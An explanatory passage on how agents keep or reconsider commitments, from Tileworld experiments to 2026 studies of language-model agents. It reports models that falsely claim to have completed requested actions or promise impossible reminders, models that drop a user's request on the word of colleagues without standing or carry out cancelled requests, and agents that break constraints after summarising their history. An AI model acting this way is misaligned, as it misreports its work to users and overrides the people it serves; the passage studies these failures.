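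David Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler rule in a version of the same world. Their cautious agents reconsidered their plans at every tick, their bold agents reconsidered only after finishing a plan, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents "stubborn", since changing one's plans can also be bold.

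The experiment supports Bratman's claim that stability is useful to agents whose deliberation takes time. But it measured points, and every agent's goal throughout was to earn them, so it can't show whether an agent should keep a plan after it has dropped the goal the plan served.

### Cariani's rule for reconsidering

Cariani argues that later researchers never properly worked out the override. Bratman, Israel and Pollack were proposing a general architecture and left its details open. Most of their successors either ignored the override or, like Kinny and Georgeff, replaced it with another mechanism. Pollack and Ringuette did specify one, but it depends on how many points a hole is worth. If an agent needs two more points to reach a target as early as possible, a nearby hole worth two may be better than a distant one worth ten, but it would never trigger their override.

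Cariani objects to generalising the override so that it reopens the question whenever an alternative is sufficiently more desirable overall, because the agent would then have to work out how desirable each option is, which is what deliberation does. An override is useful only if it takes less work than deliberating, so it has to be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude.

Another approach treats deliberating as an option with its own value. In one model by Martijn Schut and colleagues, the agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of new holes, and deliberates unless the result exceeds its distance from the hole it is heading for. If it is three steps from its hole and the average distance is six, it keeps going when one new hole appears (6 is more than 3) but deliberates when three appear (2 is less than 3). Cariani doubts that these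 figures are good estimates of what they stand for. They ignore how much the new holes are worth, for instance, and he thinks the comparison is little more than a quick check of the surroundings.

Cariani's own proposal keeps the quick check and makes it general. What makes an option desirable usually depends on several factors, and the agent knows some of them at almost no cost. In Tileworld these include a hole's points and its distance. The agent should reconsider if an alternative beats its current choice by a large enough margin on at least one such factor:

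dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is how well an option does on factor i, and τᵢ is the margin for that factor. The agent compares an alternative only with its existing answer to the same question, so it compares a new hole with the hole it has chosen, not with its other intentions.

The rule takes little computation and applies to many tasks, but it would miss an alternative that is slightly better in every respect and much better overall. Cariani hasn't yet compared it with its rivals in simulations. The rule also uses only the agent's present desires to determine which factors count, so if the agent's values change, its old values don't affect whether it reopens the question.

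### Commitments under uncertainty

An agent that has promised something to someone else needs stricter rules. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, review logical accounts of agents that share a goal. Under these accounts, an agent may typically drop its part if it believes the part is unachievable, the shared goal is no longer worth pursuing, or others have dropped their parts. Durfee and Singh object that the first condition leaves open what risks the agent may take beforehand, and that the second seems to let it abandon its partners for a slightly better goal. Penalties for withdrawing discourage this, but the partners still can't tell how likely the agent is to accept the penalty and withdraw.

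One proposal is that an agent should promise a probability, and that it keeps its promise if it follows a policy that would achieve the result with at least that probability. For example, suppose a robot opens a gate for a person by flicking a switch that works 70 per cent of the time. If the robot promises at least a 90 per cent chance and has time for two tries, it must be prepared to try again if the first try fails, which gives it a 91 per cent chance. It has then kept its commitment even if both tries fail, whereas a robot that would have stopped after one try has broken its commitment even if the gate opens.

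The robot may also find the job harder than it expected, because a crowd can gather around the switch. It is permitted to plan from the start to give up in that case, if its promise allowed for this, but not to decide later to give up just because the crowd has arrived. This is close to resolute choice, though Durfee and Singh define what it is to keep a commitment and don't argue that keeping one is always rational.

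### Promises an agent cannot keep

Many recent agents use a large language model to choose their actions. They may have no separate store of intentions, only their instructions, the conversation so far and any notes they have saved. Such an agent can write a promise without having any means of keeping it. A chatbot may tell a user that it will remind her tomorrow to pay the rent, although it runs only when she writes to it.

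Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions, with and without a suitable tool such as a scheduler. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four fairly small open-weight models failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. They promised something impossible in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have already done what the user asked in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in 4.4 per cent. It usually said it couldn't do the task.

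A scheduler cut the smaller models' failures to 14.8 per cent, but they still called no tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed one. The second figure excludes replies in which they were waiting for details from the user.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrongly refused requests, with scheduler |
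|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts about when the model runs | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell it to use a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check replies and have it rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it turned bad promises into honest refusals and didn't make the models set any more reminders.

The headline rate of 45.9 per cent is probably too high. The automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators thought were fine, and correcting for this alone would lower the rate to about 31.5 per cent. The researchers wrote about half of the requests as templates, and the models failed on these roughly twice as often as on requests adapted from voice-assistant commands. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the checker, so it graded its own replies.

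These failures happen because the chatbot will not be running when the time comes to keep its promise, not because of temptation or second thoughts. Sartre's gambler is different because he could have kept his resolution.

### How far ahead to commit

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a modern counterpart to the older comparison of bold and cautious agents. Three language models looked for a coin in nine rooms without being told how the rooms were connected. Conservative agents planned only as far as they could see. Aggressive agents guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned when they hit a wall.

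Both approaches found the coin about equally often. Conservative agents made far fewer failed attempts but called the model more often. Aggressive agents given accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room is west of another 83 per cent of the time, needed around 40 per cent fewer calls than conservative ones. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and made many more failed attempts.

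Huang and colleagues count acting on a guess as a form of commitment, so they never gave the conservative agents the statistics. Part of the saving may therefore come from better information rather than from planning further ahead. The models also tended to treat likely connections as facts. That did little harm here because the statistics were right, but an agent that committed to guesses based on bad information could waste a lot of effort.

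In a second test, moving household objects, agents that wrote their plans in a formal language were an exception to the pattern, with aggressive ones failing less often than conservative ones. For general use, Huang and colleagues suggest aggressive planning where the surroundings are predictable and mistakes do little harm, and conservative planning where a mistake can't be undone. A mixed agent that started aggressively and became conservative after several failures often did nearly as well on both counts.

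### When the instructions change

Sometimes an agent's surroundings stay the same but its user changes her mind. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered the results by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, all its earlier work is still valid. If she says she would rather be near the airport, the results of both filters are out of date. She hasn't changed her mind about ratings, but the agent applied the rating filter to hotels in the wrong place.

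Chowdhury's agent decides whether to keep, patch or discard each result. In 1,080 travel-planning cases, a fixed rule that made these choices correctly cost 43 per cent less than starting again and always gave a correct answer. An agent that kept every result was right only 67 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged each result separately, it achieved only 44 per cent of the possible savings because it discarded many good results.

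Judging each result separately can't be reliable, because two steps may look identical when only one depends on something that has changed. A policy based only on the step must treat both the same way, so it will either keep a stale result or discard a good one. It works better to ask the model only what kind of change the user has made and let ordinary software trace the consequences. On 188 artificial cases, this raised GPT-4o's share of the possible savings from 28 per cent to 100 per cent and reduced the number of stale results reused from 30 to zero. Two other models did equally well with this method.

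The agent keeps its list of hotels because the list is still useful, just as the boat owner finishes her boat if it will sell for more than the remaining work costs, so neither commits the sunk-cost fallacy. But the method works only if the agent has recorded which instruction each step relied on, and it can't undo actions that have already affected the world. Chowdhury generated the changes of mind from templates, some of them reworded, and real users may be harder to interpret.

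### Who may cancel a promise

In Chowdhury's cases, the person who gave the instructions also changes them, but an assistant that works for a whole team may hear from someone else. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice asks an assistant to book a room once the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do so, and then a coworker tells it not to bother. On their view, the coworker can release the assistant only if he has standing over this promise, which means that Alice named him to decide or that company policy lets him, and being senior to Alice is not enough.

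The study tested six models in 1,440 scripted office conversations, a quarter of which were used only to develop the test. The attempt to cancel Alice's request might come from Alice herself, someone she had named, another colleague, her manager or a bot. In half of the conversations, the assistant's instructions allowed only the person who made a request, or someone she named, to cancel it. A manager could not do so by default, and the assistant was supposed to check with the requester if anyone else tried.

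The table shows how often each model made each of two opposite mistakes, and how often it did everything right. The first figure in each cell is without the rule and the second is with it.

| Model | Carried out a promise after a valid release | Dropped a promise without asking, after an invalid release | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 32% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% | 36% → 59% |
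| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% | 25% → 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 29% → 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 35% → 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 50% → 81% |

The middle column includes cancellations by managers only where the rule was in force, because without a rule it isn't clear whether a manager may cancel. It also includes forgotten promises. Llama dropped 64 per cent of its promises when nobody had cancelled them, so its figure of 61 per cent is weak evidence of whom it obeys.

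Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged Alice's cancellation but booked the room anyway a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the rule, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs after a colleague's direct request and 97 per cent after a manager's, while GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83 and 100 per cent. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol booked the room in at least 67 per cent of runs.

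The rule made all six models more accurate, but it helped far more with invalid releases than with valid ones. Being told that Alice was entitled to cancel doesn't help a model that has lost track of her cancellation. A note saying that the promise was owed to Alice raised the share of valid releases that Gemma ignored from 53 to 74 per cent, because the note still described the promise as open. The share fell to 32 per cent when the note also recorded her release.

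Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own record of promises. With the record but not the rule, most of them almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises, but they also recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Luna was fully correct in 83 per cent of runs with both the record and the rule, compared with 49 per cent with the rule alone.

Wei and colleagues take the principle that standing should matter more than rank from the philosophy of promising and earlier work on software agents. They score the models by it, but the experiment doesn't prove it. It is a sensible default, since the promise was to Alice and she is the one who would arrive to find no room. A company could still give managers the power to cancel, which would give them standing. The objection about people who can release themselves doesn't apply to the assistant, because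 it owes its promise to someone else and can't cancel the booking just by deciding to.

### Persistence compared with people's

Agents may also have to choose goals for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its recipe. Nobody told the players which potions to choose, or that they would be tested on all six at the end.

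On average, people attempted the same potion again 54 per cent of the time. They typically learned several recipes and then practised them in rotation. Most of the models repeated their choice more often than people did, but Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, repeated its choice less often than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the human pattern. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, largely by brewing potions they already knew how to make, but did worse than people on the test. In a separate task, most models, though not Gemini 2.5 Pro, also persisted with goals differently from people.

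All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Repeating a choice is also weak evidence of commitment. A model that keeps brewing the same potion hasn't resolved to do so and gives up no immediate reward by continuing. It may just be repeating what worked last time.

### What memory keeps and loses

An agent's past can also shape its behavior when it has made no commitment. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a written description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with a description of itself as decisive, with instructions to keep caveats to a minimum. The agent then dealt with a series of users who asked for quick, confident answers, and could save memories of these conversations. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

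Another model rated the agent's answers to five difficult work problems, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how far they showed the decisive style, the answers scored 2.0 at first, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the old description. The share of the change that remained, which Tallam calls the hysteresis ratio, was therefore

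(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The agent had not promised or decided to stay decisive, and its current description required it to be careful. Its memories influenced how it acted but gave it no obvious reason to act that way. They constrained it somewhat as the ropes constrained Ulysses, but nobody had put them there for that purpose.

The experiment is small, with one family of models and five problems. Tallam also never tested an agent that had the original description throughout and received the same requests for quick answers. One of those requests asked the agent to remember that this team valued speed over completeness. The agent may have stayed brief because its users asked it to, which could be a good reason, rather than because it carried over an earlier personality.

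An agent can also drop a commitment because the rule disappears from its memory. Agents often summarise their own history because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A technology consultant and investor writing in Mint describes an unnamed study of 1,323 episodes with seven families of models. The agents never broke their constraints while the full text was in front of them. After summarising, they broke them 30 per cent of the time, and some models did so 59 per cent of the time. If these figures are right, a constraint can lose its effect even though no one cancelled it and the agent found no reason against it.

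A summary can help an agent with its task more than the full history does, provided that it includes the rules. In 120 of Chowdhury's runs with GPT-5, agents that kept every message after a change of instructions succeeded 11 per cent of the time, no better than agents that started again. Agents that kept their completed work and saw only a short account of what they had done and what remained succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

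An article in Mint suggests storing an agent's mandate outside its memory and having the agent follow the mandate whenever the two disagree. That would protect a rule from careless summarising. But unless someone with the authority to change the mandate kept it up to date, it would also preserve rules the user had since cancelled, much as Gemma went on booking rooms for Alice.
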